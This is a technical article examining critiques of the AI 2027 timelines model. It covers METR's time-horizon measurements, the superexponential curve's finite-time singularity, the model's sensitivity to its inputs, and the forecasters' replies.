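# Technical critiques of the AI 2027 timelines model

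## The AI 2027 timelines model and its critics

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027, a month-by-month story in which AI systems overtake the best human programmers early in 2027 and become superintelligent the same year. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote up the story, which came with five research supplements and simulation code. One supplement, the timelines forecast, contains a quantitative model of when AI will match the best programmers at a leading AI company.

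The story reached a very large audience, and some readers went on to examine the model. They objected to the shape of its growth curve, inputs with little evidence behind them, errors in the code and how the authors had presented the results to the public. The authors conceded some of this, rejected most of it and later rebuilt the model. The technical disputes reflect a more general disagreement about whether a date produced by such a simulation is any more informative than the judgement of the people who chose its inputs.

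### How METR measures a time horizon

The simpler half of the model extends a trend measured by METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) expresses AI ability in units of human working time. It uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. Another 97 come from a collection called HCAST and take a person from a minute to 30 hours. The last seven come from RE-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning research engineering that scores AI systems against human experts, and each counts as eight hours of work.

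On this scale, picking out the shell script from a list of four files takes about three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. Writing custom GPU code that makes a trading simulator run much faster takes eight hours.

Skilled people with an average of about five years of relevant experience did most of these tasks while being timed, working more than 2,500 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. The researchers had to estimate the length of 21 tasks themselves. Each AI model tried each task about eight times, and METR counted every attempt as a success or a failure. For tasks scored on a sliding scale, the pass mark was roughly human performance.

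AI models succeed less often as tasks get longer, and the logarithm of the human time accounts for about four fifths of the variation in average success rates. For each AI model, Kwa and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve to the results:

p = σ(β · (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the probability that the AI completes a task that takes people time t, and the fit determines h and β. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the AI's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. The parameter β sets how steeply success falls off around that point. The same curve reaches 0.8 at x = ln 4, or about 1.39, so the 80% time horizon is h · e^(−1.39/β). In METR's data, the 80% horizon is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

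An AI with a time horizon of one hour can complete, at the stated success rate, tasks that would take a skilled person an hour. The AI itself may well need only minutes.

The next step is to plot each model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date. GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds, and o3, from 2025, had a 50% horizon of 110 minutes. The points lie close to a straight line, which means the growth is exponential, and the line's slope gives the doubling time. The revised paper estimates a doubling time of 207 days for the 50% horizon, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240, and 204 days for the 80% horizon. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) gives the original figures as 212 and 213 days. It also infers that if the two lines rise together about two doublings apart, then about 14 months after an AI can do a task half the time, its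 successors should manage it 80% of the time.

METR's task suite has since grown to 228 tasks in the data that *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) re-analyses, but METR still calculates time horizons the same way.

### The target and the simulation

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and Nikola Jurkovic, a co-author of the METR paper and at the time a part-time intern there, wrote the timelines forecast with forecasters from the company FutureSearch. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when the leading AI company will first have a "superhuman coder," informally an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. Under the full definition, the company could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, and each agent would on average finish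 the coding tasks of AI research 30 times as fast as the best engineer. These tasks include implementing experiments but not deciding which ones are worth running.

The forecast is also conditional. It leaves out large catastrophes, serious supply disruptions and any slowdown that governments or the companies themselves might impose.

The timelines model uses two methods. The time-horizon-extension method projects METR's trend forward until the 80% horizon reaches the level the authors think a superhuman coder would need. The benchmarks-and-gaps method starts from the date when AI reaches top human scores on RE-Bench and adds the estimated time needed to overcome the remaining obstacles. Lifland puts considerably more weight on the second method, but critics and authors have argued mainly about the first because its assumptions are easier to see.

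Both models are Monte Carlo simulations, and the code is short, around 300 lines by titotal's estimate in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. For each uncertain input, such as the doubling time, the AI 2027 forecasters give a range that they believe has an 80% chance of containing the true value. The program draws a random value for each input from a distribution fitted to its range, calculates an arrival date, and repeats the process thousands of times with fresh draws. Most of the distributions are lognormal, which means they are bell curves on a logarithmic scale. The median of a lognormal is the geometric mean of the two ends of its range.

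In a single run, the time-horizon-extension model calculates how many doublings separate the starting horizon from the required one and how many months they will take. It adds some months for the AI to become cheap and fast enough to meet the definition. It then shortens the total on the assumption that AI tools will speed up AI research along the way. Finally, it subtracts a little because companies have better systems in-house than those they have released.

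Together, the runs form a distribution of dates. The median is the date by which half the runs have produced a superhuman coder. An 80% interval leaves out the earliest tenth and the latest tenth of the runs, and the mode is the most common year. Some runs take many decades, which gives these distributions a long right tail and puts the mode earlier than the median.

### The inputs of the time-horizon-extension model

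The table gives the inputs as of April 2025, with 80% ranges in brackets. The project's website now includes later corrections and notes, but *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, a copy on the Alignment Forum without those edits, has the same main figures as the table. Horizons are in working time, at 160 hours per month and 2,000 per year.

| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
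| 80% time horizon at the start | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 80% time horizon a superhuman coder needs | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 to 4,000 hours) |
| Doubling time in March 2025 | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) |
| Probability of superexponential growth | 45% | 40% |
| Probability of exponential growth | 45% | 50% |
| Probability of subexponential growth | 10% | 10% |
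| Extra time to become cheap and fast | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | 4 months (0.5 to 30) |
| Lead of internal over public systems | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) |

The starting horizon is that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. The authors took the figure from METR's paper and entered it as a single number rather than a range.

For the doubling time they had three readings of METR's data to choose from. Over 2019 to 2025 the horizon had doubled every seven months. From 2024 onward it had doubled every three and a half, though on few data points. On SWE-bench Verified, a separate benchmark of problems from open-source software projects, the figure was two and a half months. Lifland and Jurkovic weighed these up and arrived at 4.5 months, while acknowledging that the longer trend was the more robust one. (Strictly, a lognormal with their range has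 its median at √(2.5 × 9), or about 4.7 months.)

The two forecasters disagree about the required horizon. Lifland guessed that an AI would need a horizon of about six months to take over large coding projects, measured by how long the best engineers would take on real work at an AI company. He then multiplied that figure by 20, to ten years, to convert it to METR's measure. METR's tasks come with clear feedback that real projects often lack, and METR timed competent outsiders rather than the best engineers working on code they knew. When METR gave its contractors a few issues from its own software, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. Lifland's range for the required horizon spans nearly fourteen doublings because he thought so little was known about it.

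Jurkovic, by contrast, argued that AI might outdo people at many coding tasks long before its time horizon reached months or years, because METR's method gives the human testers themselves a horizon of only about 90 minutes. He thought that even a one-month horizon would let AI automate large parts of AI research and development with little human input. The first point is weaker than it looks, because Kwa and colleagues consider the 90-minute figure artificially low. Their payment scheme gave testers a reason to guess quickly or give up and move on to another task. The rest of the argument is mostly Jurkovic's own judgment about what a one-month horizon would make possible.

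Each run of the model starts by randomly selecting exponential, superexponential or subexponential growth, according to the three growth probabilities. Under exponential growth, every doubling takes as long as the last. Superexponential growth is any growth faster than that, but in this model each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. Under subexponential growth, each doubling takes 10% longer than the one before. The authors supported the superexponential option with the recent speedup in METR's data and the intuition that, for people, the step from one-month to two-month tasks seems smaller than the step from one-day to two-day tasks.

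The model includes an allowance for cost and speed because METR did not require AI systems to be 30 times faster and cheaper than people. From a rough reading of METR's data, the authors estimated that the AI runs were already perhaps 5 to 10 times cheaper on average and about 5 times faster, so they reduced an estimate of 6.9 months to four.

Arithmetic with the central values shows how much the remaining assumptions contribute. Going from 15 minutes to Jurkovic's 1.5 months takes just under 10 doublings, and going to Lifland's ten years takes a little over 16. At a constant 4.5 months per doubling, that is about 45 and 73 months. If we count from March 2025 and adjust for the last two rows of the table, a superhuman coder would arrive in early 2029 under Jurkovic's threshold and in mid-2031 under Lifland's. METR's own extrapolation, which used the slower long-run trend, had AI reaching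 a one-month horizon at 50% reliability around mid-2029.

The published medians are much earlier than this. The difference comes from two features of the model, the superexponential option and the assumed speedup of AI research by AI. Lifland's median estimate is that algorithmic progress will be 8.5 times faster once superhuman coders exist, and Jurkovic's is 5.5 times. In the model, the pace rises towards that level during the run. Much of the dispute is about whether these two features should affect the forecast as much as they do.

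### What the model originally predicted

Lifland and Jurkovic published the following medians in April 2025, again with 80% intervals.

| Forecast | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon-extension model | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | none |
| Benchmarks-and-gaps model | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| All things considered | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

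An appendix that Lifland added in May gives his two model medians as August 2027 and December 2028. The most common year was 2026 in the first method and 2027 in the second.

The two forecasters' estimates from the time-horizon-extension model fall in the same year, which seems odd because their thresholds differ by a factor of about 80. That gap is more than six doublings, which would take well over two years at a constant 4.5 months each. Some of their other inputs also differ, so the comparison is not clean, but it hints that the model's output depends surprisingly little on how far AI still has to go, a problem that Johnson and titotal would both press.

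The bottom row of the table gives the forecasters' personal views, which they reached by starting from the models and using judgement to adjust for factors the models leave out, such as geopolitics and the wider economy. Both men's forecasts are later than those from their own simulations, and Lifland's is more than a year later than even the slower of his two. titotal sets these figures aside because the write-up does not show how the forecasters made the adjustment.

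FutureSearch's forecast is sometimes cited as 2032 and sometimes as 2033, and both are correct. Its three forecasters had a combined median of 2032 when they put their own estimates into the benchmarks-and-gaps model, and 2033 when they took everything into consideration. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, the company's own account, also gives the 2032 figure. So the published forecast already included estimates that differed by several years from its main one, made by people who had worked within the same framework.

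In the story, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. This is five months before Lifland's median from the faster method, 21 months before his median from the method he trusted more, and roughly three years before his personal estimate. According to a footnote on the scenario's front page, the authors' medians are somewhat later and the story shows "something like our mode". Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, had apparently moved his own median to 2028 before publication. In the discussion of *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, he seems to say that it was by then too late to rewrite the whole story around a later year.

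### The critics and the exchange

The first critic was Peter Johnson, who reran the model's code with different inputs and reported the results in comments on the forum LessWrong in spring 2025. Lifland credits him with suggesting or inspiring the revisions dated 7 May. In June, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a much longer critique. It deals mainly with the April model because titotal wrote most of it before the revised version went online. Lifland replied that month in a comment on behalf of himself and Kokotajlo. The AI Futures Project published a full reply, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, late in the year, by which time it had paid Johnson and titotal $500 each under a bounty scheme for criticism. On 31 December 2025, the group announced a rebuilt model.

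## The superexponential curve and its point of infinity

Lifland and Jurkovic defined their superexponential curve only by the rule that each doubling of AI's time horizon takes 10% less time than the last, and gave no equation. Johnson and titotal worked out that under this rule the horizon becomes infinite within a few years, on the same date whether it starts at 15 minutes or a few billionths of a second.

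### From shrinking doublings to an equation

Call the length of the first doubling T, and call the fraction by which each doubling is shorter than the last α, the shrink fraction. In the April 2025 model, α is 0.1 and the central value of T is 4.5 months. The horizon therefore takes 4.5 months to go from 15 minutes to 30, about 4.1 more to reach an hour and about 3.6 more to reach two hours. The total time t for n doublings is

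t = T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … + 0.9^(n−1) · T

This is a geometric series, and there is a standard way to add it up. Multiplying every term by 0.9 gives the same list moved along by one place. If we subtract the new list from the old one, everything cancels except the first term of the old list, T, and the last term of the new one, 0.9^n · T. What remains is 0.1 times the sum we want, so

t = T · (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1

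The model's code uses this formula. As n increases, 0.9^n falls towards zero and the total approaches T/0.1, or ten times the length of the first doubling. If T is 4.5 months, the horizon doubles infinitely many times in 45 months. Mathematicians call the date at which a curve reaches infinity a finite-time singularity.

titotal rearranged the formula to give the horizon on any date. For a general α, the formula implies that (1 − α)^n = 1 − αt/T. Taking logarithms gives the number of doublings completed by time t:

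n = ln(1 − αt/T) / ln(1 − α)

Since n doublings multiply the starting horizon H₀ by 2^n, the horizon at time t is

H(t) = H₀ · (1 − αt/T)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

With the model's central values and t in months, this becomes

H(t) = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58)

After 4.5 months the bracket is 0.9, and 0.9 to the power −6.58 is 2, so the horizon has doubled, as it should. Because the exponent is negative, the horizon grows without limit as the bracket approaches zero. Halfway to the singularity, after 22.5 months, the horizon is about 24 hours, or three working days. After 36 months it is about five working years, and one month before the singularity it is more than nine million working years.

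The formula gives no meaningful horizon beyond 45 months. When titotal used it to calculate the horizon in 2030, he got a complex number with a negative real part, because the term in brackets was negative and a negative number raised to a fractional power is not a real number. The simulation avoids this problem because it calculates how long a given number of doublings takes, which is always less than 45 months.

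titotal did not treat the breakdown as fatal. A curve can be a useful approximation over a short stretch even if it fails further on, and the forecasters only need this one to hold until the horizon reaches the superhuman-coder threshold. The singularity matters because it also affects the dates before it.

### How the curve compresses the forecast

The table compares this curve with an exponential curve whose first doubling also takes 4.5 months. It counts a month as 160 working hours and a year as 2,000, as the forecasters do, and leaves out the model's other adjustments.

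| Doublings | 80% time horizon | Superexponential | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 hours | 18 months | 23 months |
| 10 | 256 hours (1.6 months) | 29 months | 45 months |
| 16 | 16,384 hours (8 years) | 37 months | 72 months |
| 20 | 131 years | 40 months | 90 months |
| 30 | 134,000 years | 43 months | 135 months |
| Infinitely many | Infinite | 45 months | Never |

The superexponential curve reaches Jurkovic's threshold of 1.5 months after 29 months, against 45 on the exponential, and Lifland's threshold of ten years after 37, against 73. (In the subexponential case, Lifland's threshold takes about 14 years.)

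Getting from one threshold to the other takes almost 29 months on the exponential curve but less than eight on the superexponential one. This helps explain why the two forecasters' medians from this method fall in the same year.

Even the conversion from years to hours makes little difference. If a ten-year task meant ten years of clock time, at 8,760 hours a year, the threshold would be about two doublings higher. That would add nearly ten months to the exponential forecast and about a month and a half to the superexponential one.

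These figures use a single value for T, whereas the simulation draws a new value for each run. The range of 2.5 to 9 months for T puts the singularity between 25 and 90 months after the start. If the start is April 2025, the curve reaches infinity in January 2029 in the central case, and in May 2027 and October 2032 at the two ends of the range. The assumed speedup of AI research shortens these times.

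Johnson described the singularity as a ceiling of ten doubling periods, and at one point as a curve that may reach infinity before ten doublings, "only 1024x". The second phrase is easy to misread because the ten refers to elapsed time, measured in units of the first doubling. By the time an exponential curve has doubled ten times and grown 1,024-fold, the superexponential curve has doubled infinitely many times. The first ten doublings on the superexponential curve take 29 months and bring the horizon only to 256 hours.

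### Changing the starting horizon

The time to the singularity is T/α, which does not depend on the starting horizon, H₀. In the equation for H(t), H₀ only multiplies a factor that becomes infinite at the singularity. Dividing H₀ by a billion therefore divides the horizon on every earlier date by a billion but does not change the date of the singularity.

The starting horizon affects when the curve crosses a finite threshold, but the effect has a limit. From 15 minutes, the central curve takes 37 months to reach Lifland's threshold. From any lower start, it gets there before month 45, so a lower start adds at most about eight months.

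titotal illustrated this with a starting horizon of one nanosecond and a superhuman-coder threshold of a trillion years. The curve still crosses the threshold before the end of 2029. About 92 doublings separate the two values, which would take nearly 35 years at a constant 4.5 months each. On the superexponential curve they take 45 months, less about two hours.

A similar test on the full simulation shows how the singularity affects the published distributions. titotal credits it to a Reddit user, mambo-12345, who replaced the 15-minute starting horizon with one 60 billion times shorter, 15 nanoseconds, and changed nothing else. The median moved to 2035, but the most likely arrival date stayed around mid-2026. Johnson posted a plot on LessWrong with medians that likewise ran from 2027 to 2035.

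The median and the peak behave so differently because slightly less than half of the runs are superexponential. In the nanosecond test, these runs still finish within a few years and form the peak. The exponential runs need almost 36 extra doublings, which would take them close to 20 years to reach Lifland's threshold at the central doubling time, not counting any research speedup. The median therefore falls among the fastest of these slower runs. If more than half of the runs had been superexponential from the start, the median would also have stayed close to the singularity.

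The peak comes before the central singularity date of January 2029, partly because of the research speedup. Another reason is that a lognormal distribution's most likely value is below its median, so the simulation draws short doubling times more often than expected from the central figure.

Johnson then removed the exponential and subexponential runs. Within the superexponential group, he compared a start of 15 milliseconds with a start of four hours, which is nearly a million times longer. He shared the result as a graph, but the formula shows roughly how large the effect is. With T at 4.5 months, the curve takes 33 months to reach Lifland's threshold from the four-hour start and 43 months from the 15-millisecond start. On an exponential curve, the two would be more than seven years apart.

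He put the shift at perhaps hundredths of a standard deviation, which seems too low. The uncertainty in T alone gives the singularity date a standard deviation of about 29 months, so a shift of 11 months is roughly 0.4 standard deviations. But his underlying complaint is sound. The forecast extrapolates from what AI can do today, so a millionfold difference in that starting point should change the result a great deal, yet in these runs it moves the date by less than a year.

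In another run, Johnson isolated the curve by holding the doubling time at about four months, which puts the singularity at month 40, and letting the threshold vary over Lifland's range of 1 month to 1,200 years. By the formula, the curve reaches the low end of that range after 25 months and the high end after 37, so nearly fourteen doublings of uncertainty about the threshold produce only one year of uncertainty about the date.

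titotal noticed that the code seems to start its forecast on the day someone runs it, rather than on a fixed date. If so, rerunning it after a year with the same inputs would put the singularity a year later.

### The first replies

Lifland first responded to Johnson that medians of 2027 and 2035 are very different, so the model could hardly be insensitive to the starting horizon. He also thought it reasonable for the distributions to share a peak around 2027 or 2028, because he expected growth in computing power and the number of researchers to slow around 2029. He added that superexponential growth could make the early dates similar too.

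The point about the medians is correct, but eight years is a small change for a start 60 billion times lower. The expected slowdown explains much less, because very few exponential runs in the nanosecond test could finish by 2028 with or without it. Nearly all the runs in the peak must therefore come from the superexponential group.

Another commenter asked whether it made sense to give a superhuman coder a 10% chance of arriving within a year if current AI had a time horizon of 15 nanoseconds. The commenter was willing to excuse poor results at the 10th and 90th percentiles, especially with such extreme inputs. Johnson thought this was too lenient because, in his view, the superexponential runs, which have 40 to 45% of the weight and finish early, largely determine everything from the 5th percentile to the median.

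Lifland then changed his mind about very short starting horizons and said the model probably handled them wrongly. If AI had a much shorter horizon today, he would think aggressive superexponential growth much less likely, but the code used the same probability for every starting horizon. He called the implementation crude and asked for suggestions. He still defended the basic idea that the horizon has a substantial chance of growing superexponentially to a singularity, and he did not think it obvious that the model made this happen too fast.

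His May 2025 revision changed how superexponential growth begins. The original simulation fixed whether growth was superexponential at the start of each run. In the revised version, the probability of superexponential growth rises as the horizon gets longer, he explains in the appendix to Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast. According to titotal's reading of the new code, about a quarter of the runs are superexponential from the start and a tenth are subexponential. The rest start as exponential and become superexponential when the horizon passes a randomly chosen level.

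One of these levels is 0.045 months, or about seven hours. Getting there from 15 minutes takes nearly five ordinary doublings, which last about 22 months at the central doubling time. Doubling times start shrinking only then, so the singularity arrives after 67 months instead of 45. In such a run, a lower starting point delays the singularity because each extra doubling before the switch adds a full 4.5 months.

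This fixes only part of the problem. The quarter of runs that are superexponential from the start behave as before, and the list of switching levels starts at the current horizon by default. Lifland tells anyone who lowers the starting horizon to extend the list to match, so the simulation does not do this automatically.

### Shifting the curve to the right

In its full reply in late 2025, the AI Futures Project gives a more general answer. It accepts the algebra, including that the singularity date depends only on the present doubling time and the shrink fraction. But it objects to testing the model by lowering the starting horizon while leaving the doubling time alone, because it thinks the two quantities should change together.

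The reasoning is that doublings become easier because AI becomes more capable, not because time passes, so each horizon should have its own doubling time. If doublings take 4.5 months at a horizon of 15 minutes, they should take longer at any shorter horizon. On a graph of horizon against time, a less capable starting point then shifts the whole curve to the right rather than down.

The reply also considers the reverse case, in which forecasters do this exercise when AI has a 100-year horizon. On a superexponential trend, they would observe much shorter doubling times than today's. They would be wrong to set the horizon back to 15 minutes and keep the short doubling time, since they would have seen the doublings speed up in between.

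The project gives an example in which a time horizon of 15 minutes takes five months to double, and the starting horizon is lowered to one millisecond, almost 20 doublings below that. If each doubling is 10% shorter than the one before, the first doubling from one millisecond must take about 40 months. The horizon would take about 29 years to grow from one millisecond to 15 minutes, and would reach infinity 50 months later. With exponential growth and a five-month doubling time, it would reach 15 minutes in a little over eight years.

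The repair removes the absurd results, and the shifted curve is more sensitive to a low start than an exponential is. In the 15-nanosecond test with T at 4.5 months, the rule makes the first doubling last about 16 years and moves the singularity to the late 2180s. Anyone who accepts that the ease of a doubling depends on the current horizon has no reason to keep the doubling time fixed in these tests. The project adds in a footnote that it is unclear what a one-millisecond horizon would mean, so a model's poor results at that horizon might matter less.

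But the rule does not change the published forecast, which starts with a 15-minute horizon and a doubling time of about 4.5 months, the same values from which the rule measures every shift. The singularity still arrives after T/α months, and H₀ can affect that date only through T. The forecasters based T on trends in the data and did not derive it from the 15-minute horizon.

The rule also leaves the effect of the threshold unchanged. In the original formula, only the ratio between the threshold and the starting horizon matters, so a start 1,000 times lower has the same effect as a threshold 1,000 times higher. After the repair, the lower start causes a long delay, but the higher threshold still causes almost none. Raising Lifland's threshold from ten years to 10,000 adds about five months on the superexponential curve, compared with 45 months on an exponential. One can also defend this result,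 since a horizon that is about to become infinite will pass every finite threshold in quick succession, but the defence depends on having good reasons to expect the singularity.

### The shrink fraction

The date then depends on T and α. The forecasters gave T a wide range but fixed α at 10% in every superexponential run without explaining the choice. titotal found this hard to understand, because few inputs affect the result as much. The parameter file Johnson posted lists an 80% range for a superexponential speedup, with a note that the entry is unused. The value the simulation used, 0.1, is next to it.

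The table below applies the formula to other values of α, with T still at 4.5 months.

| Shrink fraction α | Singularity | Jurkovic's threshold | Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (exponential) | Never | 45 months | 73 months |
| 0.05 | 90 months | 36 months | 51 months |
| 0.08 | 56 months | 32 months | 42 months |
| 0.10 | 45 months | 29 months | 37 months |
| 0.15 | 30 months | 24 months | 28 months |
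| 0.20 | 22.5 months | 20 months | 22 months |

Halving α from 0.10 to 0.05 doubles the time to the singularity and delays the crossing of Lifland's threshold by 14 months. Doubling α from 0.10 to 0.20 moves that crossing 15 months earlier, and the curve then crosses the two forecasters' thresholds only about two months apart.

Lifland gave α a range in the May revision, which moved the median of the time-horizon-extension model by only one month. The shift was probably small because draws that slow the curve largely offset those that speed it up, and because the median also depends on many runs that are not superexponential from the start. It is therefore weak evidence of how the forecast would change if the central value of α were wrong.

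The rebuilt model keeps the same kind of curve but replaces α with a "doubling difficulty growth factor", d = 1 − α, for which the project planned a central estimate of 0.92. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note on a competing model, objects that this one factor could move the rebuilt model's date for an automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

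## Arguments for and against faster-than-exponential growth

Because the forecast depends so heavily on the shrink fraction, it needs support from outside the formula for the assumption that doublings will get shorter at all. Lifland and Jurkovic gave several reasons in April 2025. Lifland later withdrew one and made another his main argument, though the two had expressed doubts about it when they first mentioned it.

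The list omits the most familiar reason to expect faster-than-exponential growth, which is that AI that is good at research could speed up its own development. As titotal explains, the simulation handles this feedback separately and applies it to every run, including the exponential ones, so the case for a superexponential curve has to rest on other reasons.

For the same reason, Lifland now relates the horizon to effective compute rather than to calendar time. Effective compute is the training compute needed to match an AI's performance using the training methods of a fixed date. Growth counts as exponential if every tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor. Effective compute has grown at a fairly steady exponential rate in recent years, so the horizon's growth has looked much the same on both scales so far.

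### The argument from an infinite horizon

The most ambitious argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Sooner or later there will be an AI that outperforms human coders on tasks of every length.
2. Such an AI will succeed at least 80% of the time however long the task is, so its 80% time horizon is infinite.
3. Developers will reach it with a finite amount of effective compute.
4. An exponential curve never becomes infinite at a finite point, so the trend must at some stage rise faster than an exponential.

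METR's paper on time horizons contains nearly the same argument, in a passage that the AI Futures Project quotes in full. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means an AI that can complete every task expert humans can, with a success rate of at least X%. Its X% horizon is necessarily infinite, so the long-term trend must have an asymptote at the date it is deployed. METR adds that this does "not mean an arbitrarily capable AI", only one that can do any task people can, however long.

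METR's version is hard to dispute because its premise already includes the success rate. The step from premise 1 to premise 2 is less secure, because outperforming people is relative, while a time horizon depends on the AI's absolute success rate. In April 2025, in a passage that titotal quotes, Lifland and Jurkovic doubted that any AI would reach an infinite horizon under METR's definition. If success rates keep falling as tasks get longer, as they did for METR's human testers, even a superhuman AI has a finite horizon. titotal pointed out that the argument from these premises was the only one offered for a curve that reaches infinity, and that the people who made it would not endorse it, though the AI Futures Project had endorsed it by December.

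In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview with Lifland, host Daniel Filan gave an example of how much the relative and absolute measures can differ. Filan worked at METR at the time but was speaking for himself. METR bases task lengths on the people who succeed. Suppose only one person in 10,000 can do a certain kind of task, and that person takes an hour. An AI that succeeds at 30% of these tasks is 3,000 times as reliable as people in general, but its 50% horizon on them is less than an hour.

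Lifland agreed that this was odd. He prefers a definition based on how long a typical person for the job would take, assuming that they eventually finish, if only by trying every possible strategy. That would remove the selection effect, but nobody could measure this time for tasks lasting decades.

### Two readings of task length

titotal found the idea of an infinite horizon unreasonable in itself. A thousand-year task, he wrote, is one that would take an immortal computer science graduate a thousand years, with full internet access but no help from other people or from language models. He first thought that an AI with an 80% success rate on such tasks would be a superintelligence. After readers reminded him that some existing software already contains a thousand years of human work, he changed this to "extremely powerful". An infinite horizon, taken literally, would refer to a task that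 a person could finish only in infinite time. Since a person with an absurdly long but finite time could accomplish a great deal, he saw no reason for horizons to shoot to infinity.

Part of this objection is a misreading. An AI has an infinite horizon if its success rate stays at or above 80% on tasks of every finite length, which does not require an infinitely long task. The rest of the objection depends on what task length measures, and the AI Futures Project distinguishes two readings that it thinks people often confuse.

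On the human-relative reading, a task's length is the time successful human testers take to complete it, so an infinite horizon only requires the AI to do whatever people can do. On the intrinsic reading, length measures the difficulty of the task itself, such as its number of steps or subtasks. Some tasks would then always be out of reach, however capable the AI, so an infinite horizon seems absurd. The project uses the human-relative reading, partly because METR's method does. The project's members also know of no precise version of the intrinsic reading that forecasters could extrapolate to a meaningful threshold.

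The project adds two requirements that METR does not have. The AI must finish a task as quickly as the median person who does similar work at the company. It must also use a share of the computing power available for automated work equal to the share of human coders the task would occupy. The AI therefore gets a thousand years to work on a task that takes a person a thousand years. This answers much of titotal's objection, because the AI has as much time as the immortal graduate.

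But this argument also makes the superexponential growth partly a result of measuring ability by time horizon. The project's best guess is that the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite score from the research group Epoch AI, will rise linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, which is equivalent to exponential, not superexponential, growth in the horizon. The same steady improvement could then appear as a straight line on the index and a vertical one on the horizon scale. Someone could therefore accept the whole argument and still expect no sudden acceleration in what AI can do.

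### Success rates on very long tasks

The project considers three ways in which the success rate of a superintelligent AI might change as tasks get longer.

| Success rate as tasks get longer | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Rises | Infinite |
| Falls, but levels off above 80% | Infinite |
| Falls below 80%, but only at extreme lengths | Finite but extremely large |

A rising success rate would reverse the pattern in today's AIs. The project thinks this could happen because longer tasks come with more time and computing power. It does not dismiss the finite case but considers the two infinite cases much more likely.

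METR's fitted curve rules out both infinite cases by construction. Whenever its slope β is positive, the success rate falls to zero for long enough tasks, so every AI has a finite horizon. The horizon could become infinite only if β fell to zero or changed sign. Lifland expects the curve to flatten gradually as AIs improve at long tasks, so researchers can test his theory well before any asymptote. In the AXRP interview, he admitted that the flattening is "maybe not happening yet".

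Lifland also tested his intuition on an imaginary AI that is simply a company's human coders running 100 times faster. If the coders always performed the same way, the extra speed would only make them finish sooner, so they would succeed every time at tasks of any length and their horizon would be infinite. If their performance varied randomly, they would occasionally choose an unlucky approach and run out of time. Lifland was unsure whether this would happen more often on long or short tasks. Luck has more time to even out over a five-month task, but the right approach is more obvious on a five-second one.

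He then worked out a minimum success rate. Let p_b be the probability that a normal-speed coder succeeds. A coder running 100 times faster can make 100 independent attempts, and if they can recognise a success, the probability of at least one is

1 − (1 − p_b)^100

This exceeds 80% once p_b is above about 1.6%, which Lifland rounds up to 2%. For coders running a million times faster, p_b only has to exceed 1.6 in a million. The exercise made him more confident that a superintelligence would have an infinite horizon.

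The result depends on conditions that are hardest to meet on the longest tasks. The coder has to tell a success from a failure, which is easy on METR's tasks and often difficult in large projects. The attempts also have to be independent, and 100 attempts by someone who has misunderstood the task are not independent. Most importantly, p_b has to stay above the minimum at every length. If it keeps falling towards zero, even a million attempts will be too few at some length. The calculation makes a very large horizon plausible, but an infinite one depends on an assumption about how often people succeed at tasks far longer than anyone has attempted.

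### From an eventual asymptote to the next few years

Even if the horizon eventually becomes infinite, that may be weak evidence about how it grows between 15 minutes and ten years, as the April write-up conceded. A shrink fraction of 1% satisfies the argument because it leads to a singularity, but with a first doubling of 4.5 months, that singularity is more than 37 years away. The curve reaches Lifland's ten-year threshold after 68 months, compared with 73 on an exponential. Lifland also says that a value this small leaves too few doublings for the effect to build up.

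In reply, the AI Futures Project says that growth could conceivably stay close to exponential until just before the asymptote, but it does not expect such an abrupt change. This is a fair reason to doubt a sudden change, but it does not rule out a gradual departure from exponential growth that starts late.

In the AXRP interview, Filan asked Lifland why the curve should go to infinity in 2027 and not in 2053. Lifland called the shape of the curve one of the method's two biggest limitations, along with disagreement about how capable an AI has to be to automate coding. Filan suggested that someone with different intuitions could fit the past equally well and put the asymptote in 2045. Lifland thought this was unavoidable until forecasters had a trend with wider agreement on how to extrapolate it.

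A physicist commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog questioned whether the horizon needs to become infinite, arguing that an AI is superhuman once its horizon is longer than any task one person could complete in a lifetime. Going from 15 minutes to a 40-year working life takes a little over 18 doublings. At a constant 4.5 months per doubling, exponential growth gets there in just under seven years. A lifetime may be too low a bar, since some software took a thousand person-years of work, but that adds fewer than five doublings. Superhuman coding in this sense does not require a superexponential trend.

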